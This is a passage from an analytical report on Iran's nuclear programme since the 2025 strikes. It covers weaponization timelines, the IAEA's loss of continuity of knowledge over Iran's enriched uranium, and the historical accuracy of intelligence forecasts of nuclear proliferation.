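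The leaked figures seem to conflict with what President Trump said in public. On March 4, 2026, he told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States hadn't struck within two weeks (Time, 2026). The head of the IAEA had said the day before that there was no evidence Iran was building a bomb. Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026) suggests that Trump may have confused enriching uranium with having a finished weapon. Even enriching it that fast would have required the plants that were bombed the previous June. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the magazine that it was "not impossible to imagine" Iran having got that close, but that such a big claim needed strong evidence.

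### How long earlier programs took

A few past programs are documented well enough to show how long they took to build a first device once they had enough material. In the fastest cases, China assembled its first device within weeks of having the uranium for it, and South Africa did so in the same month that it had enough. Zhang (2024), in *Lessons from China*, used the Chinese case to argue that Iran could have a weapon in three to five weeks, and possibly less.

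| | China | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Enough uranium for a first device | 1964 | November 1979 |
| First device assembled | Within weeks | The same month |
| First nuclear test | October 16, 1964 | None confirmed |
| Version for aircraft | Tested May 1965 | Prototype December 1982, qualified model August 1987 |
| Version for a missile | Tested October 1966 | None built |

*DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026) gives the Chinese test dates, and Barletta and Ellington give the South African dates.

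In both countries, the uranium came last. South Africa finished a full-scale device without its nuclear core in 1977 and a smaller one in 1978, then waited until late 1979 for its enrichment plant to produce enough material. Its short interval therefore measures F, the finishing time when all the preparation is already done. Before June 2025, Iran, by contrast, had plenty of uranium close to weapon-grade but an unknown amount of preparation still to do.

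Albright and Burkhard's main objection to Zhang is that three to five weeks would be right only if Iran had every other component built and waiting, which they say no serious student of the program believes. They add that China had extensive Russian help and could research, develop and test without interruption, while Iran had to work under the threat of sabotage and airstrikes. Their argument is stronger on this point. China's record shows that a country can finish a weapon quickly, even with 1960s technology, but it doesn't show that Iran was ready to do so.

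Other countries' dates are even less useful as measures of technical speed. India declared in 1966 that it could produce nuclear weapons within 18 months, but tested its first device eight years later, according to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology*. The dates alone don't show whether the declaration was too optimistic or India's leaders chose to wait. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, records that China gave Pakistan a tested weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in the early 1980s. Pakistan didn't test until May 1998, two weeks after India had tested again. The History.com writer Nate Barksdale notes that North Korea tested a device three years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the date of that diplomatic step doesn't show when the country had enough material.

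Comparisons of this kind also include only programs that succeeded. Iraq, Libya and Iran's Amad Plan never produced a device, so they have no interval to measure. Averaging only the successes would make weaponization look faster and more certain than it is for a state starting out.

The historical record is more helpful on what comes after the first device. China tested a missile version two years after its first test, although it had foreign help at the start and was free to test. The United States and Israel reportedly estimated that Iran would need about the same amount of extra time, two years, for a missile warhead. South Africa took three years to go from its first complete device to a deliverable prototype, and almost five more to build a model that its own engineers considered qualified.

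## What the IAEA can still say about Iran's uranium

Every breakout estimate for Iran since June 2025 starts from uranium that no inspector has seen since the bombing began. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg is for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% as of June 13, 2025. The agency knows much less about where that uranium is now or whether Iran can reach it.

### How inspectors keep track of uranium

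Inspectors begin with the state's declaration of how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. They check the declaration by weighing containers and analysing samples, then attach seals to containers and equipment and install cameras. The seals let inspectors see on their next visit whether someone has opened a container, though they don't prevent anyone from doing so. The cameras record what happens between visits.

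The agency calls the result continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors say where declared material and equipment are. For a stock of uranium it works like bookkeeping:

expected stock = last verified stock + production since then − removals since then

While the record is unbroken, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything on each visit, and they can extrapolate over short periods. The agency used extrapolation to estimate the 8 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% that inspectors had not verified when Israel attacked. This required little extrapolation because inspectors had recently been inside the plants producing the material.

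After a long gap, however, inspectors can't work out what the state produced or removed while they were away. They can weigh whatever the state shows them when they return, but this only gives them a new starting point. If some uranium is missing, the state may blame the bombing and hand over records to support its account. Inspectors can check whether those records are consistent with each other, but they have no seals or recordings from the gap to check them against. They therefore have to rely on the state's word, which safeguards are meant to avoid.

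Centrifuges are even harder to account for than the uranium. Inspectors can compare the uranium they find with the last verified figure, but they have no such figure for centrifuges that a state built while nobody was monitoring its workshops. Finding a thousand of them wouldn't show how many more exist.

### What the agency reports and what others add

The IAEA's quarterly reports cover how much material inspectors have verified, which sites they have visited, and what the state has refused. Breakout times come from governments and outside analysts, who often calculate them from the agency's figures. For example, the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA December 6 2024 Iran Update* (2024) cites an IAEA warning that without more frequent and intensive inspections, the agency could not promise to detect it in time if Iran enriched beyond 60% or diverted material. On the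 same page, the institute gives its own estimate that Iran's 60% stock could yield weapon-grade uranium for four to five weapons in a month.

The agency comes closest to estimating weapons when it counts Iran's uranium stock in significant quantities. On that measure, its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in 2025 that Iran had enough uranium for ten bombs, but added that this did not mean it had built one.

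The agency and Western powers think most of the 440.9 kg is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a Reuters story from February 2026. In late 2025, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* also judged that the 60% stock had probably survived the strikes. These judgments are plausible, but inspectors can't confirm them, and nobody has measured the stock since the strikes. News reports can blur the difference between belief and measurement. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites the IAEA as saying that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg, although that figure predates the bombing.

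### How the agency lost track

The IAEA's record of Iran's centrifuges was the first to become incomplete. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring required by the 2015 deal, including monitoring of the manufacture of centrifuge parts. That November, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) concluded in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran diverting assets to undeclared sites.

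Inspectors kept counting the uranium at declared plants, but under worse conditions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi* reported that by September 2024 Iran had barred uranium-enrichment experts from the inspection team. Iran had also failed for years to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The agency issued its warning about timely detection in December 2024.

The IAEA's continuous record of Iran's uranium ended on June 13, 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on practical arrangements for inspections. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* described it as helping to clear the way for inspectors to return. On November 19, Grossi told the agency's Board of Governors that inspectors had been back to many of the facilities the strikes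 had missed, but not to the bombed ones, and that nobody had checked the enriched uranium for five months (IAEA, 2025). Iran International's *IAEA urges Iran to restore full access to nuclear sites* (2025) quotes him calling this check "long overdue". By then Iran had announced that the Cairo agreement was void, and the agency reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out.

Iranian officials said that Iran had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants. In February 2026, the day before the war began, the IAEA reported that it could not verify this. It had seen activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants in commercial satellite images, but could not confirm the purpose without going inside, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*.

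The 35-state Board then increased the pressure on June 10, 2026, demanding that Iran grant access and account for its near-weapon-grade uranium. It did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The interim deal between the United States and Iran that month seemed to offer another route to access. Grossi said that the deal required Iran to admit inspectors. But Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported.

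No final deal followed, and on September 9 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes council action as unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against, can veto it. Five days after the vote, Grossi said that inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

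### The report of November 13, 2026

The agency sent its latest quarterly report to member states on November 13, 2026. The report is confidential, but the Associated Press and Reuters saw it. The 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium remains unverified 17 months after the strikes, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of material this highly enriched.

The Associated Press says inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since June 2025. This conflicts with the IAEA's February report, which said they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Grossi's November statement to the Board made the narrower claim that the only inspections in the last quarter were at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Inspectors were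 there from September 12 to 15. Bushehr's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so the visit did not show what had happened to the 60% stock.

The report singles out the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which no inspector has ever entered. Iran declared the plant to the agency on June 12, 2025. On the same day, the Board passed a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance with its non-proliferation obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but the bombing started that morning. They still have not seen its design plans. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in, or whether it contains nuclear material, and says it is "increasingly concerned".

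Others have been more specific than the agency about the plant's location. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the strikes had targeted, although a senior diplomat said its whereabouts were unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive updated assessment of Iranian nuclear sites*, written five months after the strikes, also places the planned plant inside those tunnels, which it says were heavily damaged. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the same complex.

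If all of this is right, Iran may have an enrichment plant and the uranium to feed it together underground. The evidence equally fits a plant that Iran had not yet equipped at the time of the bombing, or a plant and a uranium stock that are both behind collapsed tunnels.

### Iran's reasons and the agency's reply

Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also reaffirmed its commitment to safeguards and promised to resume them fully once legal and practical conditions allowed.

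In a statement to member states on November 18, Iran gave a more specific reason. As a Board member, the United States would learn what inspectors found, and Iran saw no solid guarantee that Washington wouldn't use the information for further attacks. Iran also cited a US offer of up to $20 million for information about the Iranian nuclear program.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November he said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R, reports that a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested the requests for access might be meant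 to find out how well American weapons had worked. It also reports that a member of parliament questioned whether some inspectors worked for foreign intelligence agencies.

The agency replies that it is ready to return at short notice and that Iran can start with small steps. Its November report proposes "incremental steps", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany say Grossi has also repeatedly stated that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites, which contradicts Najafi.

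Iran's fear about targeting is reasonable, because inspectors who located the uranium could reveal a target. But that fear doesn't explain why inspectors got into only one undamaged site last quarter, since the agency already knows where the others are. Iran also seems to be withholding inspections to use in negotiations. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reported that by November 18 Grossi was saying that Tehran had tied the inspectors' return to a wider deal, and that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was.

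Nothing since the November report has changed this. On November 16 Gharibabadi said the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The Board met that week, and the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Press coverage through late November mentions no new Board resolution and no access agreement.

### From one number to a range

The familiar figure of ten bombs assumes that Iran can still use all of its uranium enriched to 60%. The table gives the number of bombs for smaller shares of the stock.

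| Share of the 60% stock Iran can recover | Uranium | Contained uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Half | 220.5 kg | 132.3 kg | 5.3 |
| A tenth | 44.1 kg | 26.5 kg | 1.1 |

Even a tenth of the 60% stock contains slightly more than one significant quantity. Allowing for losses in further enrichment, that is roughly the minimum Iran would need for a first bomb, by the agency's measure, if it used only the 60% stock. It could make up a small shortfall from its less enriched uranium, but that would take longer. The strikes could therefore have put nearly 90% of the material beyond reach without ruling out a bomb.

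How soon Iran could have the material for a first bomb depends mainly on its centrifuges, while the size of its uranium stock mostly determines how many bombs it could build. A think tank cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) estimates that the strikes destroyed nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants. The timeline now depends mainly on how many centrifuges Iran has elsewhere, and the IAEA has not been able to track Iran's centrifuge production since 2021.

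Before the strikes, Iran's breakout time was about one week. With a tenth of its old enrichment capacity, it would be about ten weeks, and with a hundredth, almost two years. With no capacity, the uranium would stay at 60%. CSIS estimates a breakout time of one to three months if Iran could still reach its uranium. That corresponds to roughly a quarter to a thirteenth of the old capacity, though more capacity would be needed if setup takes up part of that time.

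So two analysts who accept every figure in the November report can still disagree about whether Iran is ten weeks or two years from weapon-grade uranium, and whether it has enough for one bomb or ten, because those answers depend on things inspectors have not seen. Reporting the midpoint wouldn't help much. If the uranium and the Isfahan plant share the same tunnels, Iran may well have access to both or to neither, and the midpoint would not describe either case.

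The gap in inspections also weakens reassuring evidence. As Stephen N R notes, there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the inspectors' absence to move toward a bomb. Before June 2025, a lack of such evidence would have been quite reassuring about the declared plants, because inspectors were visiting them and would probably have noticed enrichment to 90%. Now they might miss it. In November, Mohammad Javad Larijani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich to 90% for propulsion systems, though this was not an official decision.

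### What returning inspectors could establish

If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could weigh and sample the uranium, examine the wrecked plants, visit the Isfahan plant for the first time, and install new seals and cameras. From then on they would have a continuous record again. How much they could say about the gap in the record would depend on what they found.

In the best case, inspectors would find nearly all of the containers, with contents that match the figures from before the attack. That would largely settle the question of the 60% uranium, even without recordings from the months in between. But "nearly all" has to mean more than nine-tenths. If inspectors found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. If they found 350 kg, more than two significant quantities would be missing. They would then have to judge whether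 the material had leaked out, was still under the rubble, or had gone somewhere else. That would be hard to determine in a bombed tunnel, and Iran's own explanation might be true but impossible to confirm.

Inspectors would also want to know whether Iran had enriched any uranium since June 2025. Samples from a plant can show whether it has handled uranium above the declared level, so they could probably answer this for the sites they entered, but they couldn't answer it for a site they didn't know about.

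Centrifuges would remain the most uncertain item. Iran had been making them without the deal's monitoring for more than four years before the strikes, and nobody has monitored production since. Inspectors could compare Iran's production records with the machines and parts they found, but matching records could still be incomplete. The institute has named a tunnel complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, as a likely place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge program. If Iran agreed, inspectors could find out what is inside, but visits to known sites can't rule out a secret one.

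## How well intelligence agencies have forecast nuclear weapons

Because inspectors are shut out of most of Iran's sites, foreign governments depend more on their intelligence agencies. Those agencies have been forecasting nuclear weapons since 1946, long enough to check their record. They have had to judge whether a weapons program exists, whether leaders have decided to build a weapon, and when it will be ready. An agency can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. In 1949, US analysts knew that the Soviet Union was building a bomb but misjudged the date by years. In 2002, they estimated when Iraq would have a bomb, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons program.

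### The Soviet Union and China

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a Brookings Institution history of such forecasts, reports that in 1946 US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 US intelligence gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates in a report issued five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, guessed the Soviets would take 20 years, and that President Harry Truman thought they would "never" build a bomb.

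During the Second World War, American intelligence correctly concluded that Germany was well behind in the race for a bomb. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton thinks the main difference was organization, since Groves ran the effort against Germany from a single office. Organization can't be the whole explanation, because Groves also made the 20-year guess.

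US forecasts for China changed direction several times. In 1957 analysts put China among the countries least likely to get a bomb soon. In 1960 they expected a test between 1962 and 1964. Then the Soviet Union cut back its aid, and in 1962 analysts thought the test might come as late as several years after 1963. By mid-1963 they were worried again. In August 1964 they saw that a Chinese test site would be ready in about two months. They still judged that China wouldn't test before the end of the year because it lacked the material for a bomb, but China tested on October 16.

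US analysts had been looking for plutonium, but China's first bomb, tested in 1964, used highly enriched uranium. In 1963 the CIA thought that China's uranium would probably not be ready until 1968 or 1969. Yusuf concludes that US intelligence "completely missed" China's progress. That is not a fair description of the 1960 estimate, which gave a range of dates that included the test. The later estimates were less accurate, even though they used more information.

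### India and North Korea

In 1966 US intelligence judged that India was the only country in a position to cross the nuclear threshold over the next several years. India tested a device eight years later. The forecast identified the right country to watch but gave no warning of the test itself. The Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, cites a CIA post-mortem in which the agency blamed itself for denying the president a chance to prevent the test.

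India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised almost everyone, although the party that had just won power had promised to make India a nuclear weapon state. Analysts knew by then that India could build nuclear weapons, but they misjudged whether its government would decide to test them. A review led by retired admiral David Jeremiah found that they had assumed Indian politicians would weigh the drawbacks as Americans would.

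A forecast that looks doubtful can later prove at least partly right, as one about North Korea did. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building an enrichment plant that could be fully working by the middle of the decade. By 2010 this looked doubtful. *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago magazine article by Koch, reports the political scientist Alexander Montgomery's argument that warnings about North Korea seemed "to track policy closely", becoming more ominous as relations with Washington worsened. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant. The CIA had been right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, but its date was perhaps several years too early.

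The error went the other way on North Korea's missiles. Officials reportedly told President Trump's first administration that it had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city. North Korea tested missiles with roughly that range within the administration's first year. Alex Bollfrass, a researcher who compared several countries' intelligence on nuclear programs, notes in Good Authority that analysts had warned for decades that North Korea would reach this point around then. As with India in 1974, the long-range forecasts were right, but analysts later misjudged how close the country was.

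### Iraq, before 1991 and in 2002

In a speech in October 2002, President George W. Bush said that before the 1991 Gulf War, the best intelligence had put Iraq eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, but that Iraq would probably have had one by 1993. Bush was arguing for another war at the time, but inspectors did find a large secret enrichment program after the Gulf War. Iraq had hidden it from the IAEA, which was regularly visiting the country's declared sites.

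The same month, the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. Most believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program around the time inspectors left in December 1998. They expected a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if Iraq could buy the fissile material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the evidence inadequate. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the program had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart it.

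The journalist Gareth Porter, who also criticizes US claims about Iran's program, blames a policy climate in which everyone assumed that Iraq had active weapons programs. The surprise of 1991 probably mattered too, because analysts who had missed a hidden program had reason to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. They also had no inspectors in Iraq, just as they have none in Iran today.

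### Three decades of predictions about Iran

| Date | Who made the forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | US intelligence, in a draft estimate | A bomb possible by 2000 |
| January 1995 | US and Israeli officials | A bomb possible in about five years |
| 2005 | US intelligence | A bomb unlikely before the early to mid-2010s |
| 2007 | US intelligence | Capable of making enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015 |
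| September 2012 | Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu | Ready for the final stage of enrichment by summer 2013, with a bomb's worth of material weeks or months later |

The later forecasts in this list were more accurate than the first two. Iran had no working enrichment plant in the 1990s or in 2000, so it is fair to call the first two false alarms. By 2013, however, Iran was two or three months from having enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, so it had gained the capability that US intelligence had described, in the period it had named. People often cite lists like this as proof that the forecasters raised false alarms, because Iran has never built a bomb, but whether Iran would use its capability was a separate question.

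The 2007 estimate is famous for reversing an earlier judgment about Iran. In 2005 the US agencies had judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In December 2007 they reported high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. They no longer claimed to know whether Iran intended to build a bomb, though they thought it was at least keeping the option open.

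A footnote in the estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization and secret enrichment. The definition left out the declared enrichment at Natanz, which was still going on and was the slowest part of getting a bomb. Many readers took the estimate to mean that the danger had passed, and Israeli officials said publicly that they thought Iran had resumed the weapons work.

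The main finding has held up, and the IAEA also concluded in 2015 that the coordinated effort ended in 2003. But in less than three years, the agencies had gone from high confidence that Iran was determined to get nuclear weapons to uncertainty about whether it wanted them.

### The US and Israeli disagreement of 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Ali Khamenei had not reauthorized the program suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked Iran on June 13, Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. He said it could have a weapon within a year, or perhaps within a few months.

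The US and Israeli governments had much of the same evidence. Neither disputed the size of the uranium stock, and both had seen the weapons-related research described earlier. Israeli officials thought the research was a move toward a bomb, or at least would soon leave too little time to stop one. US officials who saw the Israeli material were reportedly not persuaded that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb. Trump sided with Netanyahu, saying of Gabbard's testimony, "I don't care what she said." On June 20 Gabbard said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one. Her statement was about speed and did not change the March judgment about whether Iran had decided to build one.

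The US and Israeli assessments differed less than they seemed to. Netanyahu's "few months" was close to the three to six months that US intelligence then estimated, and Israeli officials had told David Albright that Iran had not decided to go ahead. The two governments disagreed mainly about how much to infer about Iran's intentions from its preparations. No public evidence has since shown that Khamenei had given an order to go ahead, but the strikes and his death changed the course of events, so nobody can know what Iran would have done without them.

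The US judgment that Iran was "not building" a weapon also came with caveats. In the assessment released in December 2024, reprinted by USIP, US intelligence warned that Iranian officials' open discussion of the deterrent value of nuclear weapons could embolden those who wanted them. It also predicted that Iran "probably will consider" enriching to 90% or threatening to leave the NPT if attacked or sanctioned further. That prediction could hardly be proved wrong, because outsiders cannot tell whether a government has considered something.

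### What researchers found when they counted

The famous cases are mostly failures, so they are a biased sample of intelligence forecasts. Friedman (2013), in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, notes that US intelligence agencies review how reports were written and hold post-mortems on notable errors, but have never systematically scored their estimates. Academics have tried to score the estimates, but their results disagree.

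*Misestimation* (2014), an article by Montgomery and Adam Mount, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It grew out of a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006). The article examines programs from Germany's in the 1940s to Iraq's in the 1990s and assesses whether US intelligence overestimated each one, underestimated it or got it about right. It also tests explanations based on policy, culture, organizations and institutions. According to the results Montgomery presented in 2010, the United States overestimated nine of the 16 programs, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran, and underestimated the other seven or got them about right. The conference paper attributes the overestimates mainly to policy.

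Bollfrass compared the nuclear estimates of US, British, West German and East German intelligence during the Cold War. He calculated that the US and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. Among the agencies' errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

Some of this conflict probably comes from what each study counts. Montgomery and Mount give one verdict per country, so a single notorious error can outweigh years of accurate reporting. Bollfrass scores many separate estimates, most of them uneventful. The results also depend on whether an estimate describes a program's present state or its future. An agency can miss work that a state has already done and still expect the bomb too soon, because it doesn't foresee the difficulties ahead. Some of the nine overestimates may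 also not have been overestimates, as the case of North Korea's enrichment plant suggests.

The most detailed scoring is in Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which covers 199 testable judgments about the nuclear intentions of more than 30 countries, all from US intelligence estimates between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% were correct. Another 54 judgments used words like "could" or "might" and were too vague to score.

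| | 1957–1958 | 1960–1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a state would seek or build the bomb: share correct | 44% | 84% |
| Predictions that it would not: share correct | 64% | 88% |
| Predictions made with complete certainty: share correct | 43% | 94% |

The scores for the 1960s are high, but most states never seek the bomb, so a forecaster can do well by always predicting that they won't. Based on the figures in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, a forecaster with no information who always said no would have been right about 58% of the time in 1957–1958 and 64% in 1960–1966. The agencies did worse than that in the first period, scoring 49%, and much better in the second, scoring 87%.

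Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. In 1960, for example, the CIA checked its 1958 estimate against what had happened since. Miller finds little support for the other explanations he tests. The first spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those where the forecasts improved, and the improvement came before President John F. Kennedy made proliferation a priority. A similar estimate from 1974 was also 89% correct.

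All this evidence is about intentions, usually over a ten-year window. But judgments with a more specific time frame were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, after allowing for differences between countries and periods. Breakout and weaponization estimates are far more specific than anything in Miller's data.

### Why the estimates go wrong

The most common error has been to assume that a country able to build a bomb will build one. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China and Israel acquired them in that time, India and South Africa did so later, and the other four never did. A month after McNamara's forecast, Kennedy told reporters that there might be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the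 1970s, leaving out McNamara's distinctions between countries that wanted the bomb and countries that could make one.

Independent experts also overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons, and Yusuf finds that they were generally more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 1966, for example, the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Yusuf also finds that every country that did get the bomb had been on the agencies' lists of suspects. Those lists also included many countries that never got it.

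Analysts also tend to imagine that a program will run smoothly. Montgomery notes in the Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery* that every other country has taken longer to build a bomb than the Manhattan Project did, because ideas and equipment are hard to move from one setting to another. He also argues that foreign help can slow a program, pointing to Libya and Iraq, which had a lot of help and failed. An analyst who counts a state's purchases and assumes everything will work when it arrives will usually expect the bomb too soon.

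Caution has also led analysts to overestimate threats. In the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of its analysis of the Soviet Union, Raymond Garthoff describes how analysts leaned toward the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate seemed to lead only to extra protection. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. Iraq in 2003 showed that overestimates can also do serious harm.

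Analysts underestimated how fast the Soviet, Chinese and Iraqi programs would move, partly because they didn't know about some of the work and, in China's case, because they were watching the wrong material. Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for large programs and for those that imported a lot, and more accurate where the IAEA had stricter inspections. Iran's program is large, has relied on imports and now has hardly any inspections, so his findings suggest that current estimates are less accurate than those from before June 2025.

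### Forecasts that governments prevent from coming true

A forecast can look wrong because somebody acted on it. If US intelligence warns that a country will have a bomb in five years and the United States then offers that country protection, it may never build one, even though the analysts may have been right about the country's course at the time. American security guarantees helped to keep West Germany and Japan from building nuclear weapons. Sabotage damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the interim deal of 2013 stopped the enrichment that Netanyahu had warned about the year before.

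This is a good defense of some overestimates, but interference slows programs down, so it can't explain why the Soviet and Chinese bombs arrived earlier than forecast. It doesn't excuse the 2002 estimate on Iraq either, because the agencies were wrong about what Iraq was doing at the time. Interference is also often foreseeable. A government that has been trying to stop a program for twenty years should expect to keep trying, and an analyst asked when the weapon will actually be ready ought to allow for that. Garthoff complains that US analysts almost never did. They treated Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans were partly a reaction to US actions.

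Analysts could avoid much of the confusion by estimating both how long the program would take if nobody interfered and how long it will probably take given that somebody will. James Acton's estimates for Iran come close to this, with less than a year if nobody interferes and even odds of a weapon within three years if somebody does. Only the second kind of estimate is a forecast in the ordinary sense, and the first is hard to check against events because somebody usually interferes.

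### How much error to expect in a new forecast

The table compares the time that agencies expected with the time that passed.

| Forecast | Time expected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb, from 1948 | About 5 years | 1–2 years |
| Chinese highly enriched uranium, from 1963 | About 5 years | Under 15 months |
| Iraqi bomb, from before the 1991 war | 8–10 years | Perhaps 2–3 years if the war had not intervened |
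| First Chinese test, from 1960 | 2–4 years | 4 years |
| Swedish bomb, from 1960 | 7–8 years | Never built |
| West German bomb, from 1960 | 6–8 years | Never built |
| Iranian bomb, from 1992 | Up to 8 years | Not built after 34 years |

In the three worst surprises, the program needed roughly a quarter of the time analysts expected. Many of the other forecast weapons never appeared, so there is no limit to how far estimates can err in the other direction. As a rough rule, a state that has decided to build a bomb could take anywhere from a quarter of the estimated time to several times as long, with a real chance that it never finishes. By this rule, the US estimate of nine months to a year for Iran would be compatible with a bomb in two or three months. For a state that hasn't decided to build a bomb, the estimated date matters less than the odds that it will decide to.

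A quarter is close to the worst case on record, and it comes from forecasts that looked several years ahead. Forecasts that look only months ahead may be more accurate when analysts can see a program's slowest steps, but they can't currently see Iran's.

There is also reason to trust analysts' stated confidence less, though how much less is unclear. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) uses more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials and finds that the officials were overconfident, though two minutes of training helped. But Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored about 1,500 real forecasts by Canadian analysts and found that they were accurate and, if anything, too cautious. The officials answered test questions, while the Canadian analysts worked on subjects they knew, in reports that others reviewed.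 Analysts seem to do well on familiar questions where they learn how earlier forecasts turned out.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up a nuclear program don't meet that condition. No government has published a case in which AI demonstrably shortened one, so forecasters have had nothing to learn from. Their position is closer to that of the analysts of 1957 than to that of the analysts of 1966, and less than half of the predictions that the 1957 analysts made with complete certainty came true. Forecasters can also easily repeat the familiar errors by assuming that a state with access to a capable model will use it for a bomb, or that the model's advice will work the first time in a real workshop.

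AI's effect may also be too small to detect from a program's total length. Suppose AI cut a one-year program to nine months. Those three months would matter a great deal to a government trying to stop the program, but forecasts of total length are usually off by much more. Forecasters therefore couldn't tell from the date of the first bomb whether AI had helped. They can do better by estimating how much time AI saves on particular tasks, which experiments can measure, and keeping that estimate separate from their much less certain estimate of the total.

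## Whether a breakout would be seen in time to stop it

Other governments care how long a bomb would take because they might want to stop it. They can't use all of that time, since some of it passes before they notice anything and more passes while they check what they have noticed. The time they have left is the response margin:

response margin = time to a bomb − time to detect − time to confirm

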